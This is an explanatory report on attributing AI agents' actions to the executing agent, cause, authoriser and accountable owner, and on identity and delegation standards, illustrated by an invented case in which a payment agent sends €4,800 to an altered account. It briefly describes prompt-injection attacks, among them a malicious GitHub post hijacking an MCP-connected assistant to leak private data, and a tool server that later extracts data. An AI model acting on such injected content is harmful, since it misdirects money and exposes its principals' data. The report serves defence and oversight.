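# Tracing AI agents' actions to the responsible agent, principal and authority in time to intervene

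## What has to be known about an agent's action, and by when

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, with little human supervision. It is built around a large language model, which takes instructions as text. The surrounding software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts and observes the outcome. By this definition, a system that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, pays and checks the receipt is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

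An agent acts through tools, which are programs such as an email reader, a database or a bank's payment interface. When it does, an error in generated text can change a record or lose money. A service normally admits any caller that presents a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that opens access. Authority is different from a credential. It is what somebody has permitted the agent to do, for whom, within what limits and until when. A payment key may open every account a company has, even if the person who set the task wanted only one invoice paid. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that asking which credential an agent used is too narrow, and that one must ask whose authority the agent exercised, for what task, and through which chain of actors.

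The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. The operator is the organisation that configures and runs the agent. A company that runs agents for its own purposes is both principal and operator. When a customer uses a bank's assistant, the customer is the principal and the bank is the operator. Larger tasks may go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents. Delegation means passing authority to an agent that stays visible as a separate actor. The delegation chain is the ordered set of links from the principal through each agent to the tool call.

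It is not entirely clear how common such chains are. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding assistants were the clearest exception. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on controlling agents while they run, calls most enterprise deployments multi-agent, "often by accident rather than by design". Both can be right, since agents that nobody connected still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

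### Four questions about one action

When a person changes a record by hand, one name usually settles what an investigator wants to know. With agents there are four questions, and they can have four different answers:

- Which agent executed the action?
- Which agent or input caused it?
- Who authorised it?
- Who must answer for it?

In an invented example, a stock agent writes to a stock database at 14:02, raising the reorder quantity for a brake part from 100 boxes to 1,000. The stock agent executed the write, but the cause was a forecasting agent that mistook a supplier's count of single pieces for a count of boxes of ten and passed on the figure of 1,000. Switching off the stock agent would therefore not fix the fault. The authority for the write came from a warehouse manager, who had allowed the agents to adjust reorder quantities. The company has made its head of logistics responsible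 for the whole system, so she must answer for the write even though she has never heard of the part.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish who had permission to act from who caused an outcome, and consider tracing causes across several agents a largely unsolved problem. In their example, one agent delegates a task to a second, which runs a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records the second agent's call, but nothing about the agent that started the task or how the add-on was chosen. An investigator who relies only on the log can identify the agent that made the call, but may well mistake it for the cause of the outcome.

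Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised it and who is accountable. The authoriser and the accountable party may be the same person in a small firm, but they can differ. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The delegation lapses when the period ends, while the ownership entry has no end date. If the agent traded one minute later, it would be acting without authority, and Alice would still be the accountable owner.

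The question of who must answer for an agent's action should be kept separate from the question of what caused it, because the decisive cause may never be found. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harmful action that follows 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls, at the end of a chain that runs from the developer through the operator, the user and the agent to the tools. No link is obviously responsible, and an attacker can design an attack to spread the blame as widely as possible. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as a system owner or an approver. An operator can do that before any agent has run, at least for its own internal purposes, even though it cannot yet know what will cause a harmful action.

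In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. Reid and colleagues are more confident, and hold that mature standards can already link agents to accountable principals inside one organisation. Part of the difference is probably the standard of proof, since a company can more easily record the link in its own directory than produce evidence an outsider would accept.

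### A misdirected supplier payment

In another invented case, Dana manages purchasing at a manufacturing company. She lets a purchasing orchestrator pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice. The orchestrator has two sub-agents. The invoice agent reads incoming email and extracts the amount, the supplier and the account number. The payment agent sends transfers through the bank's payment interface. Before each transfer, the company's software checks that the amount is within the limit and that the supplier's name is on the approved list.

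An emailed invoice looks as if it came from an approved supplier, but somebody has altered the bank details. The invoice agent extracts the new account number, the orchestrator passes it to the payment agent, and the payment agent sends €4,800 to the wrong account. The company's purchasing agents share one credential at the bank, so the bank's log shows only "purchasing-service".

The payment agent executed this payment, but the main causes were the altered email and the invoice agent that took the account number from it. The orchestrator also contributed by passing the number along unchecked. The company operates the agents and has to answer to the supplier, which is still waiting for its €4,800. Whether anyone else bears the loss depends on law and contract.

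Authorisation is harder to establish. Dana permitted payments to approved suppliers. The amount was within her limit and the name on the invoice was on her list, but the account belonged to a stranger, so nobody had authorised this payment. Software that compares only amounts and names cannot distinguish it from a payment she did authorise.

Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs, which help show why an investigation of such a payment can go wrong. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. Here it runs from Dana to the orchestrator to the payment agent to the bank. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it flowed, in this case from the email through the invoice agent and the orchestrator to the payment agent. An investigator who follows only the delegation graph will miss the email. They point out that an inbox appears in both graphs,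 because an agent needs permission to read it and it can also supply hostile text. In Dana's case, a false account number was enough, without any instruction to the agent.

The misdirected transfer went through, the orchestrator marked the invoice as paid, and no error appeared. Much of the research on tracing agents' behaviour starts from a failed task and looks for the step that broke it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that auditors also need to trace single actions to their basis when the run as a whole succeeds, and this payment shows why. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe the underlying weakness using the term "zone of indifference", which comes from the study of human organisations and means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. As chains of agents lengthen,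 each agent can pass on a slightly wrong request that breaks no rule. The payment agent received a well-formed order for €4,800 and had no rule against paying it.

### What a full answer contains

Besanson proposes a minimum record for actions of this kind. The name SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints; the last are rules that must hold whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Every entry in the system's running log has to carry an attribution tuple, an ordered set of six fields:

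$$\alpha = \langle \mathbf{P},\ \text{planner},\ \text{executor},\ \text{tool},\ \text{auth},\ C_{\text{eval}} \rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{P} = [p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k]$ is the call chain, where $p_0$ is the principal who started it and each later $p_i$ is the agent at depth $i$. For Dana's payment, the fields would have the following values.

| Field | What it holds | The €4,800 payment |
|---|---|---|
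| $\mathbf{P}$ | The call chain, from the principal down | Dana, purchasing orchestrator, payment agent |
| planner | The agent that selected the action | Purchasing orchestrator |
| executor | The agent that issued the tool call | Payment agent |
| tool | The specific tool | The bank's payment interface |
| auth | The authority that everyone in the chain had in common at that moment | Pay approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per invoice |
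| $C_{\text{eval}}$ | The constraints evaluated for this call, with outcomes | Amount within limit: passed. Supplier's name on approved list: passed |

"Purchasing-service" appears nowhere in the table. It is the name of a credential, and the tuple has no field for one.

The last row contains no check of the account number. If the company had declared such a check and the software had skipped it, an auditor could find the omission mechanically by comparing the log with the list of declared constraints. Dana's company never declared one, so its log matches its rules perfectly even though the money is gone. Besanson concedes that when a rule misses a class of harmful actions, an auditor can check the system only against the wrong specification.

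The invoice agent is missing too, because it was never part of the payment's call chain. The orchestrator called it, received its result, and then called the payment agent separately. Besanson proposes storing the log as a tree that keeps every sub-agent's own tuple, rather than merging them into a summary such as "the agent decided to pay". An investigator could then find the neighbouring branch where the invoice agent opened the email. But a tree of calls shows only which agent called which, and in what order. To show that the account number in the payment came from that email, the company also needs a record of where the data originated. For this, Besanson separately proposes tagging imported content with its source.

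The tuple covers execution and authority well, and the cause in part. It has no field for the person accountable for the action. Dana is first in the chain because she started the task, and the company would have to keep its list of accountable owners elsewhere. The tuple is also a design, so it shows little about current practice. Besanson tested the wider framework on a simulated procurement task, measuring how many rule violations got through rather than how quickly an investigator could find the right agent.

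### The deadline

Every action has a deadline, the last moment at which somebody can still stop or reverse it, and some deadlines leave plenty of time. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email, deleting the database or executing a financial trade as irreversible. The stock write at 14:02 falls somewhere in between, because anyone with access can set 1,000 back to 100 until the reorder goes out to the supplier.

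Payments are harder because the money leaves the organisation. Reid and colleagues write in their glossary that once an action has crossed that boundary, the organisation that started it cannot reverse it alone. Recourse then moves "at human or legal speed", which is far slower than the agents inside the organisation work.

Besanson builds the deadline into the rules and calls it a "reversibility window". In one worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a human decision, and if none comes, the system refuses the order. Human review that takes longer than the window is too late, however careful the reviewer. A €4,800 payment would fall below the €50,000 threshold, so no person would see it.

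Suppose Dana's company reconstructs the whole chain, with every field correct, two days after the transfer has become final. The company can still show the supplier what happened, pursue whoever received the money, settle who bears the loss, and add the missing account check so that the next altered invoice fails, but it can no longer stop the €4,800 transfer. Nian and colleagues make the same distinction: blocking an action as it runs prevents harm, while checkable records make accountability possible afterwards. Besanson likewise says that audits after the fact can document a violation but never prevent it.

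The two purposes also require different amounts of knowledge. To hold the transfer, the company needs to know which transfer it is and have a reason to doubt the account; it can determine fault later. To prevent a repeat, it needs to know the cause. If it halted only the payment agent, the invoice agent would keep passing the false account number to whatever pays the next invoice. In a dispute over the loss, the company may need all four answers, in a form the other side will accept. An incomplete answer before the deadline can therefore be more useful than a complete one after it, provided the incomplete answer is correct.

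The time available for any of this is what remains before the deadline after subtracting the time needed to notice, trace and stop the action. If the company knows only the name "purchasing-service", its quickest move is to have the bank block the shared credential. That halts every purchase the company has under way and may not recall a transfer the bank has already accepted.

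## Giving each agent an identity of its own

Dana's purchasing agents share one credential at the bank, so nobody reading the bank's log can tell them apart. Companies get into this position in ordinary ways, which *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, treats as decades-old security mistakes that agents have revived. Employees give an agent their own password. Developers give it an API key, a fixed string that lets anyone who has it use a program's interface. Others run the agent on their own computer under their own user account, so every command it issues carries their name.

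An agent that works under a person's login impersonates that person, so the record shows only the person. The OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, gives two examples from its members in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Private equity firms let AI assistants go through documents and email for planned acquisitions under a partner's credentials, and insurers had agents decide claims under human adjusters' logins. The submission names no firms and gives no count, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. If an agent decided a claim wrongly, the log would point to an adjuster who may never have seen the claim, and blocking the login would lock out the adjuster along with the agent.

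A shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, at least keeps the adjuster's name off the agent's actions. But such accounts have no designated owner or expiry date, as Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026), so an investigator learns only that some program acted. API keys have the further problem that anyone who copies one can use it, and NIST notes that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tokens should be safer because they are credentials that a server issues for a limited time, but members of the OpenID Foundation's group had seen agents in production using tokens that lasted four months. The Foundation wants most tokens to expire within minutes.

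### What the surveys measured

Two figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, come up repeatedly in discussions of this problem, and both are easy to overstate.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, and 28% said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all environments. A further 46% could do so in some environments, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a news article on the same survey. Because the wording included systems, a respondent who could trace an action only as far as a scheduling program could also have answered yes, though the Alliance has elsewhere described the difficulty as mapping actions to a "human sponsor".

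The other figure, that 68% cannot tell an agent's actions from a person's, comes from an online survey of 228 professionals in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 32% of them said they could distinguish the two "very clearly". The 68% are everyone else, presumably including people who can distinguish them fairly well. Retellings tend to drop the words "very clearly". In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, for example, an executive of an identity vendor cites the survey as finding that 68% could not tell an AI's actions from a person's. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly.

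Strata Identity paid for the first survey and Aembit for the second. Both companies sell identity products for agents, and both helped write the questions. Respondents also rated their own ability to trace agents' actions, without having to trace one. The surveys make it likely that only a minority of organisations can reliably trace agents' actions everywhere, but they are poor evidence that two thirds cannot trace them at all.

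Baron asked how respondents' agents appear when they act, allowing several answers. Of the respondents, 43% named a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Half estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering, and some said more than ten days. A shared key takes minutes to set up, so it is not surprising that people use one.

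### What to name

An agent's "own identity" could refer to the language model, the deployment (the model with its instructions, tools and owner), one running instance of that deployment, or a single task. Dana's company, for example, might run twenty copies of the payment agent at busy times, each handling many invoices.

| What has the name | What an investigator can distinguish | What the operator can switch off | Cost when agents live for minutes |
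|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Actions that used one model version from those that used another | Every agent that runs on the model | Very low; names change only with new versions |
| Deployment | The payment agent from the invoice agent | All twenty copies of the payment agent | Low; one registration, plus keeping its owner up to date |
| Running instance | The copy that sent the €4,800 from the other nineteen | That copy alone | A new identity at every start, and a record that outlives it |
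| Single task | The altered invoice from others that the same copy handled | That job, while the copy carries on with the rest | A new credential for each job, which every service has to check and log |

A model name alone is nearly useless for attribution, since all of Dana's agents may run on the same model. It still helps after a faulty update, when the company wants to find everything the new version did. The deployment name is the natural place to record who is responsible for an agent. Kalyanasundaram would register each agent with a liable owner and its model version. Retiring an agent would also remove the identities of any sub-agents it had created.

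The OpenID Foundation's group distinguishes five identities: the code, the running instance, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the subject on whose behalf it acts. Two agents with the same code and model can behave quite differently if their standing instructions differ, and the group says that existing frameworks cannot represent this difference in context. If somebody edits the payment agent's instructions on Tuesday and the deployment keeps its name, an investigator on Friday will treat Monday's agent and Wednesday's as the same agent. A version number for the instructions would prevent this. The group leaves open whether an updated agent should keep its identity at all, and Booth and colleagues ask whether the descriptive data in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

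The finer levels are harder to manage mostly because they require so many identities. If the company handles 400 invoices a day and starts two sub-agents for each, it creates 800 instances a day. Registering them by hand at five minutes each would take almost 67 hours of work for every day of purchasing, so the company has to issue identities automatically. The record also has to outlast the agent, because an instance that ran for three minutes will no longer be on any list of running agents when an investigator checks an hour later.

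Short-lived instances also change how an operator shuts down a faulty agent. Once the instance that misread an invoice has ended, revoking its credential (withdrawing it before it expires) achieves nothing, and the next instance will start with the same fault. The operator has to stop the deployment from creating more instances. A company therefore probably needs several levels of identity in the same credential: a stable deployment name that can be traced to an owner, an instance number and a task number.

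### Issuing a short-lived identity

Inside one company, a mature way to automate this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving identities to running programs, called workloads, without first giving them a password. SPIRE is software that implements it. Both rely on key pairs. A program signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For Dana's payment agent, the process would go as follows.

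1. An administrator writes a rule on a central server. Any process that runs the approved payment-agent software on the company's purchasing machines may have the name "purchasing/payment-agent".
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The payment agent starts and requests an identity from the helper. It presents no secret.
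4. The helper checks with the operating system which process made the request and what software it runs, and compares the result with the rule.
5. If they match, the helper creates a new key pair and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the name. The helper passes the certificate and private key to the agent.
6. When the agent connects to another service in the company, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The service can now log the agent's name.
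7. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires. SPIRE's default lifetime is one hour.

No long-lived secret is stored in a configuration file, and a stolen certificate is useless without its private key. A thief who got both could use them for at most an hour. Deleting the rule stops new certificates from being issued, but an agent that already has one can keep using it for up to an hour, unless the services it contacts also check a list of blocked names. Waiting for the certificate to expire is too slow to stop a payment that becomes final in seconds.

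SPIFFE assigns a name to whatever matches the administrator's rule. All twenty copies of the payment agent match the rule above, so they all get the same name. To tell them apart, the company has to put an instance number in the name or log each certificate's serial number. Sub-agents that an orchestrator runs inside one process also share an identity, because they run as a single program and the helper gives that program a single identity. To give them separate identities, the company has to run them as separate processes or add another layer that tells them apart.

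The method also does not extend beyond the company. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure on which a program runs. Dana's bank cannot inspect her company's machines. It could agree to trust certificates from the company's server, but it would be relying on the company's checks rather than its own.

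### Making a copied token useless

Banks and other outside services more often use OAuth, a standard in which a server issues tokens that grant limited access. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so the service admits whoever presents it. If the payment agent's token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the file can make payments, and the bank will attribute them to the payment agent. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, prevents this by tying each token to a key.

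1. The payment agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It requests a token from the bank's authorisation server and attaches a short signed statement that contains its public key.
3. The server puts a fingerprint of that public key, $f_{\text{token}}$, into the token.
4. With each later request the agent sends a newly signed statement. This contains the public key again, the type of request and its address, the time, a serial number for single use, and a fingerprint of the token.
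5. The bank's payment interface checks the signature and confirms that the statement fits the request and is recent. It also checks that $H(k_{\text{proof}}) = f_{\text{token}}$, where $k_{\text{proof}}$ is the public key in the statement and $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints.

Someone who copies the token alone cannot produce the signed statement. If they also copy one statement, they can at most repeat a request of the same type to the same address within a short period, and the bank can prevent even this by recording the serial numbers it has seen and rejecting repeats.

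This gives the bank a more trustworthy log, provided that each agent has its own key. Agents that share a key are as hard to tell apart as agents that share a password. The standard signed statement also does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the amount and the account number. DPoP therefore gives evidence that the payment agent's key was used to make a request to the payment interface, but does not prove that the €4,800 or the account number arrived as the agent wrote it. The bank would need a signature over the payment details to prove that.

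All of this also depends on the server that issues the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. An attacker with such a key can issue a token in any name and bind it to their own key, and their requests will then pass the DPoP check. NIST finalised its guidance on protecting tokens in September 2026, covering signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens.

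A company cannot adopt any of this alone, because the services its agents call have to support it. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation's group complained that most providers of language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access to their models. A common workaround is a gateway, a program that accepts the agent's short-lived credential and swaps it for the key that the outside service requires. This keeps the key away from the agent, but the outside service receives only the gateway's key, so the company has to rely on the gateway's log to learn which agent made the call.

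### Agents that meet outside websites

Identifying an agent is harder when it visits a website whose owner has never heard of its operator. Letting the agent sign up does not help much. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools, relied on a system in which any program could register with a server and receive credentials. South describes the result as a large number of anonymous clients, with no link to a developer, an organisation or anybody else who could answer for them. Each client has a unique identifier, but an investigator can do very little with it.

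Signed web requests let a website link an agent to its operator. The operator publishes a public key at a fixed place on its own internet domain. Its agent signs each request, including the website's name and an expiry time, and states where to find the key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the website's name, a dishonest site cannot replay a request it has received to another site. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard, specifies how to sign requests, and an Internet Engineering Task Force group has been developing Web Bot Auth, a version for automated visitors.

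A website can use a valid signature to find the operator's domain, but not to identify the operator's customer. If a travel company signs for all its customers' agents with one key, an airline that receives a fraudulent booking can complain to the travel company or block it entirely, but only the travel company can work out whose agent made the booking.

A registry, which is a list that links agents to their owners, could supply the information that the signature leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep a registry recording who owns each agent, where it runs, what it may access and how it authenticates, but only 21% of respondents to its 2025 survey kept one in real time. The Agent2Agent protocol provides a looser equivalent between companies, in which an agent publishes a card describing its identity, abilities and login requirements. Kalyanasundaram welcomes the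 addition of signatures to these cards, because a malicious agent could otherwise claim skills it does not have. However, a signature only confirms who published the card, so readers must still trust the publisher for the claims on it.

Consumer agents also need to be linked to the people who use them. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue agents with authenticators bound to a user's identity. A website could then distinguish Sarah's agent from Sarah and still link it to her. In August 2026, NIST described this work as in its early phases.

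Giving each agent its own identity also raises a privacy objection, which *Indicio* illustrates with an invented traveller named Sarah. She has lent an agent the login to her frequent flyer account, and it redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. The airline cannot tell whether the request came from her, her husband or an intruder. A key of its own would identify the agent, but if it shows the same key everywhere, websites can combine their records to track where she travels. A central registry would let the airline shut the agent off in one place, but the company running the registry could see every booking she makes, and her agent would stop working if the registry failed.

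Indicio sells an alternative, in which a bank or government vouches for Sarah and her agent forms a separate, unlinkable connection with each business. The company has an obvious interest in raising the objection, but the objection is still valid. It applies mainly to keys that belong to one person's agent, since a key that a travel company uses for a million customers reveals little about any of them. Separate identifiers also make tracing slower. An investigator following one harmful agent across three websites would find three unrelated names and have to ask whoever issued them to connect them. That could easily take longer than the time left to stop the agent.

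NIST's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, limited the initial project to agents inside enterprises and put off external agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, many with dozens of pages attached. NIST then decided to include consumer cases, its identity lead Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them.

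On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, be traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal and temporary access, and leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. Meanwhile, NCCoE is inviting comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The project currently offers principles and a reading list of standards, but no tested design that a company could copy.

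### What an identity does not prove

A verified identity is a much better starting point than "purchasing-service", and certainly better than a name an agent chose for itself. It establishes that the holder of a particular key made a request, though people are tempted to infer more from it.

Authentication does not establish permission, so Surapani and colleagues call it necessary but insufficient. Kalyanasundaram similarly argues that workload identities are better at showing what a program is than whom it is acting for. The bank could be certain that it was dealing with Dana's payment agent without knowing whether Dana had set a limit of €5,000 or €50. That information has to be sent separately, in a token that names both the agent and the person who delegated to it.

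Knowing an agent's identity also does not ensure that it will behave well. The OpenID Foundation's group describes a tool server that offered a random fact of the day and appeared harmless at first, but later began extracting data. Its identity could have been valid throughout. South suggests adding an agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity so that services can judge the risk. This seems sensible, but those details describe what the operator deployed and cannot guarantee how the agent will respond to an unfamiliar input.

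The source of an instruction is the hardest thing to recover from an agent's identity. In May 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious post on the software platform GitHub could take control of an AI assistant connected through MCP and make it leak data from its user's private projects. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the assistant, and argues that narrower permissions would have limited the attack. That is probably right about the permissions, but an identity alone would have changed only the log. The assistant would have been named correctly there, but it would still have carried out the attacker's instructions.

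Dana's payment has the same weakness. If the payment agent has its own certificate, a key that never leaves its machine and a separate credential for each invoice, the bank can identify the exact copy that sent the €4,800 and block only that copy. But the transfer still goes to the wrong account, and neither the certificate nor the credential contains any trace of the altered email.

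## Carrying authority from the principal to the last tool call

Besides proof of the payment agent's identity, the bank needs a token that names both Dana and the agent and sets out the agent's limits. OAuth has had a standard way to produce such tokens since January 2020, described in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. A program hands a token to an authorisation server and gets a different one back. If the new token uses impersonation, it names only Dana, and the bank cannot tell the agent from Dana herself. If it uses delegation, it names Dana as the subject, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and names the agent separately as the actor.

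The server decides which kind of token to issue, but it can issue a delegation token only if the program sends a token identifying itself along with Dana's token. The standard makes the program's own token optional. If a developer leaves it out, the server can issue only an impersonation token, and the bank's log won't show the agent.

### Dana's token at each hop

Suppose for now that the bank accepts tokens from the company's own authorisation server. The €4,800 payment would then involve two exchanges.

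1. Dana logs in and receives a token whose subject field, "sub", contains her name. The token can also have a "may_act" field, which names the orchestrator as a party that may act for her.
2. The orchestrator sends the server Dana's token and its own. The server checks both, confirms that "may_act" names the orchestrator, and issues a new token. The subject is still Dana, and an actor field, "act", now names the orchestrator.
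3. The orchestrator gives this token to the payment agent along with the order to pay.
4. The payment agent sends the server the token it has just received and its own, and requests a token for the bank.
5. The server issues the final token. The payment agent is now the current actor, and the orchestrator moves one level down.

Without its expiry time and issuer, the final token looks like this:

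```
{
  "aud": "bank-payment-interface",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "pay-invoices",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

An investigator who finds this in the bank's log can read the delegation chain from Dana to the orchestrator to the payment agent in a single entry. The invoice agent is missing from it, as it is from the call chain.

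Under the standard, the bank must decide whether to accept the payment using only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, which is the outermost name in "act". Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". Suppose the company learns at 14:00 that somebody has taken over the orchestrator, and at 14:05 the bank receives a token with the orchestrator's name nested inside. A bank that follows the standard can log the name but cannot use it as a reason to refuse the payment. Instead, the company's authorisation server has to refuse the exchange when the payment agent asks for it.

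This rule makes some sense, since the bank knows nothing about Dana's orchestrator and would otherwise have to keep track of every customer's internal agents. But it means that a complete chain in the token gives the bank no extra power to stop a payment.

The nested names are also weaker evidence than they look. The server signs the token as a whole and the orchestrator does not sign its own entry, so the bank has to rely on the server's record of who was involved earlier. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating such a chain over several exchanges, and proposes six profiles to supply them. The chain can also list more names than there were agents, because some software adds an agent a second time when it exchanges the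 same token twice, for example to narrow its scope and then to change its destination.

### Narrowing authority at each hop

Attenuation is the rule that each link in a delegation chain may pass on no more authority than it received. If $G_0$ is the set of actions that the company permits Dana, and $G_i$ is the set that the grant at hop $i$ permits, then the agent at hop $n$ may perform only the actions in

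$$P_n = G_0 \cap G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n$$

An intersection is contained in each of the sets that form it, so $P_n$ is always contained in $P_{n-1}$. If an agent tries to grant more authority than it has, the excess has no effect.

Suppose Dana's company lets her approve invoices of up to €20,000 from suppliers A, B, C and D. She gives the orchestrator a limit of €5,000. The orchestrator uses a badly written template that gives the payment agent a limit of €10,000 and includes supplier E, which is not on the approved list.

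| Grant | Amount per invoice | Suppliers | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to Dana | €20,000 | A, B, C, D | 18:00 |
| Dana to orchestrator | €5,000 | A, B, C, D | 17:00 |
| Orchestrator to payment agent | €10,000 | B, E | 14:30 |
| What the payment agent may do | €5,000 | B | 14:30 |

The intersection consists of the smallest value in each amount or time column and the suppliers that appear in every row. A service that checked only the last grant would accept a payment of €8,000 to supplier E, which neither Dana nor the company had allowed.

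The altered invoice names supplier B, is for €4,800 and arrives at 14:10, so it satisfies every column. Attenuation can restrict only what the grants describe, and none of them mentions an account number. If the company added a column with the account on file for each supplier, the transfer would fall outside the intersection and fail.

It also doesn't limit what several agents do in total. If twenty copies of the payment agent each have a limit of €5,000 per invoice, together they can send €100,000 without any copy exceeding its authority. To prevent that, the copies have to draw on one shared budget. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

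Token exchange allows the server to narrow a token but does not require it to calculate an intersection. The token's scope field is a list of words such as "pay-invoices", and each service decides what they mean. The "auth" field in Besanson's record is supposed to contain the intersection, so somebody has to build software to calculate it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The classic example is a compiler that had permission to write to its operator's billing file. A user without access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but nobody had allowed the user to destroy the records.

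Agents can easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose a trainee who may view invoices but not pay them asks the payment agent to pay one. If the agent has a standing permission at the bank, the payment goes through. A delegation token can prevent this because its subject is the trainee. The trainee has no authority to pay, so the intersection is empty even if the agent itself is allowed to pay.

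The altered invoice gets past this defence. The token's subject is Dana, who does have authority to pay, and the person who sent the email does not appear in it. Dana was entitled to delegate to the orchestrator, the orchestrator to delegate to the payment agent, and the payment agent to pay supplier B €4,800. The bank received a genuine, unexpired token. Every hop is valid, but a stranger chose where the money went. Surapani and colleagues similarly describe injected instructions as untrusted content that borrows a human user's authority.

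A chain can also fail when an agent combines permissions that are harmless separately. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. It can leak the documents by email without exceeding either permission. Checking each request separately will not catch this, because the email service has no information about what the agent read earlier.

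### Getting a new token at every hop

Companies can carry authority along a chain in several ways, which differ in what the last service can check and how often the agents have to contact a server. Token exchange requires one request to the server for each hop, so the server can narrow the token, refuse the exchange or record it at every link. The server should also authenticate each program before exchanging a token, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

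The final service can verify that the server issued the token, that the token is meant for this service, and that it has not expired. It can also verify who the principal and current actor are. When the service belongs to another company, these checks help only if that company trusts the server. Dana's bank probably would not let every customer's server issue tokens for its payment interface.

A separate draft on chaining identity and authorisation across domains addresses this problem. The payment agent would obtain a signed grant from its own company's server, then present it to the bank's server, which would apply the bank's rules and issue its own token. The bank would still rely on the company's claim that Dana authorised the payment, but it would control what the token can do. The draft had passed the IETF's steering group by June 2026 and was waiting for publication, according to *OAuth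 Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

### Passing one token through the company

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that belongs to one transaction and lasts for minutes at most. A central service issues the token when a request enters the company's systems. The token contains a transaction number, the principal, a narrowly stated purpose and details that must stay the same, such as the amount. Every program that handles the request passes the token on unmodified and can check its signature and expiry time without contacting the central service. If an agent changed the amount in the token from €4,800 to €48,000, the signature check would fail.

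Whether this would have saved Dana's €4,800 depends on where the signed details come from. If the central service takes the account number from the invoice agent, it signs the false number, and every later program protects that number from alteration. But the draft also lets the service work out details itself. If the service took supplier B's account number from the company's own supplier file, the payment software could compare it with the one in the order and refuse the transfer.

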